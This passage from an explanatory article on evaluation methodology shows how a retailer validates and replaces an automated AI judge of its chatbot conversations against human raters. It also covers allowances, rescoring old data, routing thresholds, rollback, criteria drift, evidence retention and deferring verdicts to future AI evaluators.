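| Rater 1 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Rater 2 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 22 |

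The rest are ties. The raters' counts are the same in every row because, with three raters and a yes-or-no verdict, a rater can be closer only where all three raters agreed and the judge did not. Judge B did at least as well as rater 1 on 188 conversations (94%), and rater 1 did at least as well as B on 182 (91%). With a ten-point allowance, B has to score significantly above 81%, and it does. B also beats the other two raters, so it passes. Judge A beats only rater 1, so it fails.

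The result depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues used 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. With 15 points, judge A would beat all three raters and pass, even though it accepts 40% of the badly handled conversations. The retailer therefore has to fix the allowance in advance and set a separate limit on the errors that matter most to it. If a judge may accept at most 15% of bad conversations, B appears to meet the limit with 10%. But the anchor set has only 50 bad conversations, so B's true rate could plausibly be 22%, and the retailer should collect more of them before relying on B.

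A judge that shares the raters' mistakes will also pass, because the only standard the test uses is the raters' verdicts. Even so, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried, all from 2024, passed it on a set of MT-Bench comparisons with expert ratings.

The original test works best when all raters rate the same items, but at most companies they don't. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to this case. It repeatedly draws small panels of human ratings, replaces one rating in each panel with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't drop by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and judges passed about half of the tests on real data.

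The retailer next runs both judges on every new conversation for two weeks, while its official report still uses A. This shows the gap between the judges on current work, and people can look into the conversations on which they disagree. Then it has B rescore a random sample of stored conversations from earlier months. Suppose the chatbot really improved between January and September. If each judge's error rates were the same in both months, the average results would be:

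| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations handled well | 65% | 75% |
| Judge A's pass rate | 75.1% | 80.5% |
| Judge B's pass rate | 63.3% | 71.5% |

A report that used A for January and B for September would show a fall of 3.6 points, although the chatbot had improved by ten. Using B's scores for both months shows a rise of 8.2 points. The retailer keeps A's old scores beside the new ones, so anyone who relied on an earlier report can see what changed. It also has people rate some of the January conversations, in case B makes different mistakes on the older chatbot's answers. The retailer can then use an audit sample to correct the pass rates themselves.

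The routing threshold has to change too. With judge A, the retailer sent raters every conversation where the judge's confidence was below 0.80. Judge B's confidence is rarely that low, so the old threshold would send raters only 200 of the 20,000 conversations each month. On a labelled sample, the retailer finds that B is right 70% of the time when its confidence is below 0.95, while raters are right 82% of the time on the same items. Above 0.95, B does better than the raters. A threshold of 0.95 sends raters 1,600 conversations a month and should produce about 192 more correct verdicts than using B alone.

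Finally, the retailer plans how it would switch back to A. It decides in advance what would trigger the switch, such as an audit in which B passes more than 20% of bad conversations. For three months it keeps running A on a random sample, and it keeps all of A's verdicts. If B fails, the retailer makes A the official judge again and has it score the stored conversations it missed. This works only while A is available, which depends on the provider unless the retailer runs the model itself. If A becomes unavailable, people have to rate more of the conversations until another judge passes the test.

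### Criteria that change and evidence that nobody kept

Using an anchor set assumes that people will keep wanting the same thing. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people need criteria to grade outputs but also work out their criteria by grading them. The paper calls this criteria drift. The retailer's raters might at first pass any answer that states the refund policy correctly. After reading a dozen conversations in which customers then had to ask where to send the parcel, they might decide that a good answer also includes the return address.

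If the retailer doesn't record the new criterion as a new version, its chatbot will seem to have got worse. An automated judge can rescore old transcripts under the new criterion with fairly little effort, but the human labels in the anchor set still reflect the old one. If three raters each spent three minutes per conversation, rating all 200 again would take 30 hours in total. Luo and Gao deal with this by regularly adding newly reviewed conversations to their reference sets and keeping a separate fixed set for testing each new version of a judge. The fixed set also needs new labels when the criteria change.

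A better judge also can't use evidence that the platform never stored. If the retailer had kept only the chatbot's messages, no later evaluator could establish whether the customer with the kettle got her refund. The evaluator would also need the payments log and the refund policy from that day. For a research agent, the platform would need to store the code, the data and the failed experiments. It is hard to predict what a future judge will find useful, so when in doubt it is better to store the original records than a summary.

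Privacy limits which conversations the retailer can keep for rescoring. Some customers will ask it to delete theirs, and it may have a legal duty to delete others after a certain time. The conversations that remain may not be typical. If dissatisfied customers request deletion more often than others, rescoring what is left will make the old chatbot look better than it was.

### Leaving a verdict to a future evaluator

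Storing evidence also lets a platform postpone a judgment. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, has proposed leaving some judgments to future AI evaluators. For example, a funder might have two long research plans that neither its experts nor its current AI judge can rank. It could store both plans with their supporting data, write down the question, and specify how to choose the evaluator, such as by picking the model that scores highest on a named test in 2030.

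The verdict would come too late to help choose a plan, but the funder could ask its reviewers to predict it now and later reward those who were right. That would give the reviewers a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody can settle yet.

There are serious objections to this. The reviewers would be predicting which plan a future model will rate higher, and that may not be the better plan. If they expect the model to favour long, confident plans, they will favour those plans too. The developer of the chosen model might have an interest in the result. Unless the funder limited the model to evidence available at the time, it might also mark down a sensible plan that failed through bad luck.

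The hardest problem is checking the model's verdict. A top score on a test in 2030 would show that the model is good at that test, but not that it can rank research plans that people can't. The funder could first try the model on old plans whose results are known, as long as it hadn't learned those results in training.
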